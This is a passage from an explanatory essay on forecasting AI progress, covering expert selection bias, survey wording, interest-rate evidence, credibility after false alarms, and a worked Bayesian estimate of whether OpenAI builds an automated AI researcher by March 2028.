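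In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle isn't true in general. He may have a point, partly because a layperson seldom knows how good an expert is. If able people who could have followed anyone choose a particular expert, their choice is some evidence of that expert's ability. Still, engineers at three companies who have all seen the same chart aren't hundreds of independent witnesses, and neither are columnists who all quote the same sceptic.

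Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the town that day will be able to see whether there is one. A layperson can therefore recognise an expert who often gets such predictions right without understanding the method.

Matthews relies on this kind of evidence. As a journalist in 2015, he criticised the effective altruism movement for its interest in AI risk, partly because he assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if the risk were serious. He now says he was wrong and has much more trust in the people who warned early. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in a 2024 report that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. That figure looked wild at the time but turned out to be too low.

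Matthews is admitting a mistake, which counts in his favour. But he now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, and he chose his examples after seeing who had succeeded. He notes that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, did badly. The successes he lists also concern investment and technical progress, so none of them tests a forecast of human extinction or of 30% annual growth, which he still thinks unlikely.

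### Who becomes an expert, and which dates reach the public

A group of honest experts can still be biased if people with one opinion are more likely to join it. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2060 and students' guesses are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090. If only those who expect it before 2060 go into AI research, the median guess among researchers will be 2045, which is fifteen years too early, even though the students were right on average.

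Publicity adds to the error, because a researcher who expects AGI in three years gets interviews, while one who expects it some time after 2070 has little to offer a journalist. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives rough guesses for the size of both effects, around two decades for the optimism of people who enter the field and less than a decade for the tendency to publish early dates. At the time, most forecasts lay decades ahead. Adding twenty years to a forecast of 2030 today would make the wait six times as long, which is hard to justify. Critics are self-selected too, because someone who finds AI impressive is unlikely to become a professional critic of it.

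Selection can explain why a group is optimistic, but not why its members change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers the same 264 people gave in mid-2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the superforecasters', from 7.50 to 7.89.

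### Six dates for different events

Published forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus has two questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about a more capable system. The AI Futures Project focuses on when AI will be able to take over all the programming at a leading AI company. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about tasks and occupations separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used the most detailed definition.

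| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Late 2020s to early 2030s, depending on the forecaster and edition |
| Metaculus, general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
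| AI Impacts survey, tasks (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | A system on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations (2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

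The panel's forecast depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two questions. The superforecasters' conditional median date was 2047.

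The panel's short-range answers are a reason to wonder whether 2050 is too late. The experts expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for 8-hour tasks at the same success rate. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would reach 8 hours in under six months, so they must expect a sharp slowdown.

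Two people can also give very different dates without disagreeing about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates people who expect today's methods to produce AGI by the early 2030s from people who think something more is needed. A third group, the economic sceptics, may accept an early date for AGI but not expect the economy to change until the 2040s or later. This is the gap between capability and adoption in Dev's calculation.

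### How wording moves the answers

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on whether they were asked when machines could do every task or every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but they were 69 years apart. Either date alone would look much more certain than it is.

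In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. Critics objected that respondents had no option for less progress, and that the word "slow" suggested this was the least they should expect. One of the researchers answered that people had to choose the scenario that matched best, so the slow option also covered anything slower. That reply is logically fair, but the label still suggests a minimum. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

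The critics also found a plain error. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. An expected share of votes isn't the probability of winning. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Someone certain that the panel will split 40, 35 and 25, with rapid progress last, would answer 25% for rapid progress while thinking it has no chance of coming first. The institute has corrected its report to give the 23% as the expected share of panellists. Its 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

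Questions about tiny probabilities are even more sensitive to how they are asked. In another of the institute's surveys, from 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### What interest rates imply about AI

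Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their bets might be more reliable than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If either belief spread, saving would fall and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

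r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and people who bet on higher rates could make a fortune.

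Share prices would be harder to interpret, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The prospect of extinction would lower them. The prospect of rapid growth could move them either way, because it would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits.

The test works well against people who are confident that AI will transform the world within ten years, but is weak against more moderate forecasts. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a model in which bonds become irrelevant after "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (unlimited abundance). A 20% chance of either before a bond matures therefore cuts its price by 20%. This adds about 2.3 percentage points to the annual yield of a ten-year bond, which would be hard to miss, but only about three-quarters of a point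 to that of a thirty-year bond. The 30-year real rate rose by more than twice that amount between March and December 2022. The Ramsey rule with ordinary growth also gives a real rate of 3%, nearly double the actual figure, so something other than AI was keeping rates low.

Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid this difficulty by measuring how bond yields changed around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. In their model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think doom or bliss less likely. But 15 dates is a small sample, and other news also affects bonds. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed and frightened investors rushed to buy government bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which covers a wider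 set of releases, suggests that market beliefs may not have moved overall.

Yields have risen a lot since then, and in autumn 2026 the ten-year US Treasury yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. Financial Express reports that analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth. Those hopes would account for about 14% of the rise, and inflation and government deficits for most of the rest. The 5.34% includes compensation for expected inflation, so it isn't comparable with the 1.6% above.

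The theory has gaps too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. People may well save less if growth brings more of what they already buy, but they might save more if they expected to be able to buy twenty extra years of healthy life. On the other hand, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that interest rates should rise well before such AI arrives if people's wealth at that moment determines how much AI labour they control. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence against its early arrival.

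It is also unclear how many investors have thought about the question. In September 2026, GlobalCapital advised bond investors to worry about inflation and debt before worrying about AI catastrophe. That makes sense for next year's returns, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Dev should therefore treat low real rates as moderate evidence against a transformation within ten years. They are weak evidence about Amodei's prediction, since unemployment could reach 10% without growth getting close to 30%.

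### Crying wolf

People who make bad forecasts should lose credibility. Many people apply this principle to those who warn about AI, and think they no longer deserve to be heard because new AI systems keep coming out and the world has not ended. But how much credibility they should lose depends on what they said.

Suppose an alarmist gave a 90% chance of disaster by the end of last year, a moderate warner gave 10%, and a sceptic gave 1%. No disaster happened, an outcome to which they had given 10%, 90% and 99% respectively. Relative to the sceptic's credibility, the moderate's should fall by about a tenth and the alarmist's by a factor of ten.

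Many of the supposed false alarms weren't forecasts of disaster. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misinformation and other misuse. Campaigners who wanted rules for models above a certain size were asking for a precaution, though some set the threshold so low that they now look foolish. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

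A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and the fact that little went wrong afterwards doesn't show that the "millennium bug" was imaginary. But anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning worked, so a sceptic should ask whether places that prepared less did worse.

The complaint is strongest against people who won't give dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects superhuman AI, so he can't lose credibility by missing a date or gain it by getting one right. Groups are harder to judge. Blaming every safety researcher for the most extreme campaigner's claims is unfair, and for the same reason Matthews shouldn't credit a whole community with the accuracy of its best forecasters. People who wrongly say that nothing will happen should lose credibility too, including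 those who gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025.

A warning from someone who has lost all credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. In Aesop's fable, the boy's lies gave the villagers good reason to stop believing him, but no reason to think there were fewer wolves.

### Arguments that one cannot refute

Scott Alexander describes a more general defence against clever people in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Eventually he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, and he realised he couldn't trust his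 own sense of what was convincing in this field. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore any argument against it, even one he couldn't answer.

Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. He thinks most people are right to reason this way most of the time, because otherwise any smooth talker could persuade them of anything.

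Someone who hears a long and brilliant argument that AI will kill everyone can use the same defence. This seems reasonable, and they should use it just as readily against one like it that says AI can't. But the defence gives less guidance about AI than about the Bronze Age. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, so Alexander could rely on their consensus. AI researchers' forecasts differ by decades, so a layperson who ignores all their arguments is left with a base rate, such as the 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

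Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. If something everybody takes for granted is false, only people who still take strange arguments seriously will find out. Matthews ran into this drawback in 2015, when he dismissed as speculation a case that relied on reasoning about machines nobody had built.

The policy also applies only to arguments, and much of the evidence about AI now consists of observations. Dev may be unable to judge a theory of runaway self-improvement, but he can ask its supporters and critics what they expect to see by the end of 2027. If their answers differ, he can wait and check them against what happens.

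## Reaching one probability and revising it: a worked case

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and supporters and critics expect different things to happen before then. OpenAI publishes figures on its progress, and outsiders have begun to test how well AI systems do research. Dev can use the target date and this evidence to work out a probability and keep revising it. His probabilities are illustrative, and readers can use their own numbers in the same steps.

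### What OpenAI said it would build

In an October 2025 post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when he was asked on a livestream when AGI would arrive, he said OpenAI would rather build the researcher and "define what that means" than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

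The descriptions have varied since. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the phrase "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) said only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its staff. In September, Fortune (2026) took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions. An AI that ran a third of OpenAI's experiments under supervision would meet the June description but fall far short of Fortune's.

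OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards the researcher goal. The *Research acceleration* update of 18 November gave success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

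### A criterion that an outsider can check

Dev can't use OpenAI's wording, because OpenAI would decide what it meant. He borrows a method called shadow evaluation from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent is given the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

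Dev writes:

"By 31 March 2028 OpenAI has an AI system that can do the research for a machine-learning paper without human help. Outside researchers give it the central questions of ten unpublished papers submitted to leading conferences. Two independent experts rate the system's paper a weak accept or better for at least five of the ten. The researchers publish the result by 30 September 2028. If nobody runs such a test, the answer is no."

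The last sentence lowers the probability because OpenAI might build a capable system and refuse to let outsiders test it. Without that sentence, though, the question might never get an answer. The numbers are also a compromise. A system that succeeds on only 30% of such questions would still pass a ten-question test about 15% of the time. A hundred-question test would be more reliable, but it is unlikely to happen because careful grading takes experts days per paper.

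A more serious objection is that the criterion may test the wrong kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. An AI could automate most of the second kind and still fail Dev's test, so Dev writes down two other versions of it. In the easier one, OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has an automated AI researcher. In the harder one, the system also has to choose the questions.

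### Half a percent to start with

By the end of 2026 there will have been seventy calendar years without AGI. Davidson's formula, with his central value of 300, then gives a probability of 2/371, or about 0.5%, that AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028. Dev needs a shorter window, which lowers the probability slightly, but a system that does AI research is a smaller achievement than one that does virtually all cognitive work, which raises it, probably by more.

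Another reference class gives a much higher base rate. Fye and colleagues scored dated technology forecasts, and 38–39% of those looking up to ten years ahead came close enough to count as successes. By their rule, a forecast made in October 2025 for March 2028 could miss by almost nine months and still succeed. Dev doesn't start from this class because it mixes easy forecasts with hard ones, but it does show that a reasonable person could choose a base rate other than 0.5%.

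### Extending the line to March 2028

METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months, there will be nearly six more doublings by the end of March 2028. The horizon would then be about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. Many conference papers take about that long, so a person who trusts this trend could think the target is well within reach.

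OpenAI's own figures give a much shorter horizon. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was perhaps two and a half hours. The pace of growth looks similar to METR's. By October the agents did four-to-eight-hour tasks more reliably than they had done two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. But if a horizon of two and a half hours doubles every four months, it reaches only 48 hours, or six working days, after seventeen months.

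METR used set tasks and an Anthropic model, while OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge real requests from its staff. The real requests may be harder, because nobody wrote them to have a clear answer. They may also have changed over time, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

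Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that AI systems can complete long tasks if the tasks are specified exactly. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, describes Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which agents can run a program but not read its code, and must write their own version from scratch. He reports that AI systems have completed week-long programming tasks. Agents can find their mistakes by comparing their version's behaviour with the original's, a check that open-ended research doesn't offer.

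Dev takes 40% as the estimate of someone who relies mostly on METR's line but allows for the chance that it bends or doesn't apply to research.

### The intern and the rejected papers

OpenAI's announcement that it had reached the intern goal is weak evidence that its 2028 target is achievable. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and did the measuring. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would keep an experienced person busy for days, but it doesn't specify a success rate. The same post says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Assuming a 95% chance that OpenAI would make this announcement if the 2028 target is achievable and an 85% chance if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1.

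The details are more useful than the announcement. In October the agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. Infobae also reports where OpenAI's researchers said their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on the main training phase credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his own idea had started to work only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, and some complained that agents lack "research taste". OpenAI gains from seeming close to its target, so complaints from its own staff deserve more weight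 than its praise.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same weakness from outside. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, as well as chips for experiments. The agent surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The papers' authors still gave its work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on experiments that were too small to settle them. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of rethinking the study, and it finished with more than half its budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

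This test was important but small. The graders were coauthors of the study, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The rejections were also not very surprising. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn a weak accept or better. But nine of eleven were too pessimistic about the engineering, expecting errors that the agent couldn't resolve.

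Suppose the chance of two rejections in summer 2026 was 75% if the target is achievable by March 2028 and 95% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.79, which would lower an estimate of 12% to a little under 10%. A sceptic who treats the rejections as proof that the target will be missed has to believe that an AI on course to succeed in 2028 would have been writing acceptable papers twenty months earlier.

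Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, AI companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers, which could speed up progress. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

### A feedback loop that does not yet sustain itself

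Dev might expect faster progress than the trend suggests if AI systems are already speeding up the research that improves them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without adding staff or computing power.

They measure AI capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On their figures, a 1% rise in research effort eventually makes AI algorithms about 1% more efficient, and each 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points. An extra point therefore leads to another full point only if it makes research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9%. Each point then leads to about 0.6 of a point in the next round, 0.35 in the one after and so on, for a total of about 1.4 extra points before the effect dies away.

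So the loop adds to progress but doesn't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result also bears only indirectly on OpenAI's target. OpenAI could build an automated researcher through ordinary growth in spending, and that researcher might speed up progress very little if experiments had to wait for chips. The paper removes a reason for Dev to go above METR's line but gives him no reason to go far below it.

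Dev bases an illustrative estimate of 10% on the agents' record in actual research, including the intern figures, the rejected papers and the weak loop.

### Two ways to combine three estimates

Dev now has 0.5% from the base rate, 10% from the record in research and 40% from the trend in task lengths. The ordinary average is

(0.5 + 10 + 40)/3 = 16.8%.

He could also take the geometric mean of the odds. He turns each probability into odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

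(0.00503 × 0.111 × 0.667)^(1/3) = 0.072.

Odds of 0.072 mean a probability of 6.7%. The same three estimates therefore give 17% or 7%, depending on the rule.

The average is correct if only one of the three ways of reasoning is sound and Dev has no idea which. The optimist's 40% then contributes 13 points, so the result can't fall below 13% however small the other two numbers become. That makes sense if the optimist may be right, but less so if the 40% is high because of a mistake.

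The geometric mean treats the three estimates as imperfect readings of how strong the evidence is, so one very low estimate can pull the result down a lot. If the base rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the result would drop from 7% to 3%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single estimate of zero would make the result zero, whatever the other two were.

The two rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 for everyone. With the geometric mean, Dev gets the same result whether he updates the three estimates before or after combining them. With the average, updating each estimate first gives 25%, while updating the combined 17% gives 29%. The results differ because the evidence should also change how much Dev trusts each way of reasoning, and an average with fixed weights doesn't include that change.

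Neither rule works when people have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% for a diagnosis and run independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each doctor arrives at 80%. Averaging their estimates also gives 80%, but someone who knew both results would multiply the ratios and reach 94%.

Dev's base rate ignores the news about AI, while the other two estimates already include it. Strictly, he should start at the base rate of 0.5% and update on everything he has learned, and he can use this to check the combined figures. Getting from 0.5% to 7% takes a total likelihood ratio of about 14, and getting to 17% takes about 40. A ratio of 14 seems easy to defend after the progress of the past few years, but Dev is less sure about 40.

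### The same evidence in several articles

In November 2026 a reader could have seen OpenAI's success rates in the company's own report, in Infobae and in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). Suppose the figures have a likelihood ratio of 2. Counted once, they raise an estimate from 10% to 18%. A reader who counted them three times, once for each source, would reach 47%. The September announcement had spread in the same way, through Fortune and through Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

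Shared sources are harder to spot in research papers. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% depends on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the reports they list include Anthropic's own claim of roughly a fourfold gain, so the paper is not a fully independent check on the AI companies. Its lead author also works at METR, whose time horizons are the basis for Dev's 40%. This doesn't make the paper wrong, but if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, both the company's statements and the paper's estimate may be too high.

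Combining estimates can also hide the problem. If a friend gives 40% after looking at METR's chart and Dev adds that as a fourth estimate, the average rises from 17% to 23% and the geometric mean from 7% to 11%, though nobody has learned anything new. Dev can prevent this by noting the source of each estimate's figures and merging estimates that share a source before combining them with the rest. His own 10% and 40% aren't fully independent, because he used OpenAI's success rates for both.

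### One number and a range

Dev settles on 10%, which is the middle of his three estimates and lies between the results of the two rules. To see how much other choices would change the result, he tries two other sets of estimates. The geometric mean of 0.3%, 5% and 20% is 3%, and the average of 1%, 20% and 60% is 27%. He reports "about 10%, and between 3% and 27% on other assumptions I could defend".

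The range from 3% to 27% shows how much the answer depends on judgement, and so how far a good argument could move him. It doesn't mean that the true probability has some stated chance of lying between those figures. If he has to bet or make a plan, he uses 10%.

He reports the other two versions separately. He gives a 50% chance that OpenAI will announce success by the deadline, since the company has already announced the intern and decides for itself what counts as success. If the system also has to choose its own questions, he puts the chance at 4%. A journalist who asked him whether OpenAI would get its automated researcher could accurately quote him at 4%, 10% or 50%, so he always states the criterion with the number.

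### Why a predictable change should happen now

Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. Suppose that Dev expects an agent's paper to earn at least a weak accept by the end of June 2027 with a probability of 70% if the 2028 target is achievable and 20% if it isn't. At his present 10%, the chance of such a success is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25.

If it happens, Bayes' rule takes him to 0.07/0.25, or 28%. If it doesn't, he goes to 0.03/0.75, or 4%. His average future estimate, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the one he has now:

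0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%.

This always holds for someone who follows Bayes' rule, and is called conservation of expected evidence. It means that nobody can plan to become more confident on average. If Dev says that a success would take him to 28% and a failure would leave him at 10%, his average future estimate is 14.5%, and his numbers contradict one another. Believers make this mistake when they count every success as evidence and dismiss every failure, and sceptics make it when they do the reverse.

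The rule concerns the average, so one direction of change can still be more likely than the other. Dev has a three-in-four chance of being at 4% next summer, but the less likely rise to 28% is large enough to balance the smaller, more likely fall.

It also shows how to treat news everybody expects. Dev is fairly sure that OpenAI's next report will include higher success rates. Say the chance is 98% if the target is achievable and 90% if it isn't. Higher rates would then raise his 10% estimate only to 11%, while flat or falling rates would lower it to 2%. Someone who feels sure that the next model will impress them and lead them to believe the target is achievable should believe it more today.

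### What Dev writes down in November 2026

Dev lists events that would change his mind and gives each a deadline. Each row shows the result of starting from 10% and using Bayes' rule to update on that event alone. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Chance if the target is achievable | Chance if it isn't | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's paper earns a weak accept or better in a new shadow evaluation by 30 June 2027 | 70% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
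| OpenAI reports at least 70% unassisted success on four-to-eight-hour tasks for June 2027 | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| OpenAI's researchers credit an AI with the central idea behind a major model by 31 December 2027 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| OpenAI postpones the target or replaces it with an easier one by 31 December 2027 | 10% | 50% | 2% | 17% |

He chose 70% for the second row by extending the recent trend. The odds of success on these tasks rose from 0.15 in March to 0.54 in October. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about 2.3 in June 2027, equivalent to a 70% chance of success.

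Dev can't multiply the rows together, because a better model would make all of the first three events more likely. Once one of them has happened, he learns less from the others. He will also have to lower his estimate if the deadline is getting close and none of them has happened.

### Raising the bar

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" but had concluded that it didn't.

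When a machine passes a test that was supposed to require intelligence, either machines have become more intelligent or the test required less intelligence than people thought. Hofstadter chose the second explanation for chess, and he was right, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. But he had to give up a claim he had made in print, and that should have made him less sure of his judgement about what other tasks require. A sceptic who blames the test every time, and is equally confident about the next one, isn't learning from his mistakes. Hofstadter did eventually reconsider, saying in 2023 that progress in AI had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

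A sceptic may replace a test that proved too easy, as Chollet has done with later versions of ARC-AGI, provided they first change their estimate by the amount the old test required. If an agent's paper earns a weak accept in 2027, Dev can object that reviewers are too lenient, but only after moving his estimate to 28%. If he already doubted the reviewers in November 2026, he could have lowered the figure for that row then.

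### Moving the date

A predicted date that keeps slipping is sometimes a sign of poor forecasting. Over eleven years, I. J. Good's central estimate for the arrival of an intelligent machine moved fifteen years later. Forecasters who notice that their date always moves later can expect it to move again, and should adjust it now.

But a forecast date can reasonably move later just because time has passed. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an even chance of arriving by 2031, according to Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 their even-chance date was October 2032. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster had given AGI the same chance of arriving each year, if it had not already arrived, and an even chance of arriving by mid-2031, six and a half years ahead. After eighteen months without AGI, the even-chance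 date would still be six and a half years ahead, in January 2033. The real date moved by slightly less, so on this assumption the other news of those eighteen months slightly favoured an earlier arrival. If the forecaster had instead expected AGI at almost exactly the middle of 2031, eighteen months without it would not have justified moving the date by more than a year.

To tell the difference, Dev looks at a claim with a fixed deadline. The forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance gave 50% for AGI by mid-2031, and should lower that to 41% after eighteen months without it. This drop is consistent with the rule about averages, because there was a 15% chance that AGI would arrive in those months and raise the estimate to 100%. Someone who moves the central date to 2033 but still says "50% by 2031" has revised only one of the two numbers.

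OpenAI hasn't moved its date, but it has changed its wording. In October 2025 the goal was a "true automated AI researcher". In June 2026 it was that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of research in tandem with people. In September OpenAI again promised an automated AI researcher, this time one "that can work under human supervision". Altman had said at the start that OpenAI would define the term, so it hasn't broken a promise. Nor did it invent an easy definition of the intern after the event, since Heaven had reported in March that the intern would handle tasks lasting a few days. Still, the target is so flexible that OpenAI could announce success in March 2028 in almost any plausible future. Dev gives that announcement a 50% probability, and if it comes without an outside test, he will mark his own question "no".

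## When a belief calls for action now

Anna, the graduate who accepted Amodei's warning, dropped her plan to train as a lawyer the day she read it. Even if the warning is true, it doesn't justify that decision on its own. Anna also has to believe that junior legal jobs will disappear before her training pays for itself, that the career she picks instead is safer, and that she would lose something by waiting. She could start the course, see how many juniors law firms hire that year, and leave if hiring was poor.

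People often move straight from "this technology will matter" to "we must act now". Acting now makes sense only if three more things are true:

- The technology has a sufficient chance of arriving within the relevant period, meaning the time in which the proposed step could make a difference.
- The step would help if the technology arrived.
- Delay would cost more than people could gain by waiting to learn more.

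It can therefore be right to do nothing this year about a technology that will almost certainly matter, and to act today on one that will probably never arrive.

The relevant period depends on lead time, which is how long a preparation takes before it starts to protect anyone. For example, a large quantum computer, if anyone manages to build one, could break much of the encryption in use today. Michele Mosca, who works on quantum computing, suggests adding the years that information must stay secret to the years needed to replace its encryption. If the total is longer than the time until such a computer exists, some secrets will come out, because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 25 years and needs 8 years to change its systems. A quantum computer built within the next 33 years could expose some of those records. The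 hospital's manager can think such a machine is unlikely before 2050 and still have a good reason to start this year.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a new technology would cause a loss of 1,000 (in millions of pounds, say) when it arrived, and a proposed protective measure costs 20. There is a 40% chance that the measure would prevent the whole loss; otherwise it would be useless. A year's study would show whether it would work.

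If the decision-makers wait for the study, they avoid paying for a useless measure. On average this saves them

0.6 × 20 = 12.

But waiting also leaves them unprotected for longer. Suppose the measure works as soon as they pay for it, and the technology has a 1% chance of arriving this year. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4.

The 0.4 is there because a useless measure wouldn't have protected them anyway. Waiting saves 12 and costs 4, so they should wait.

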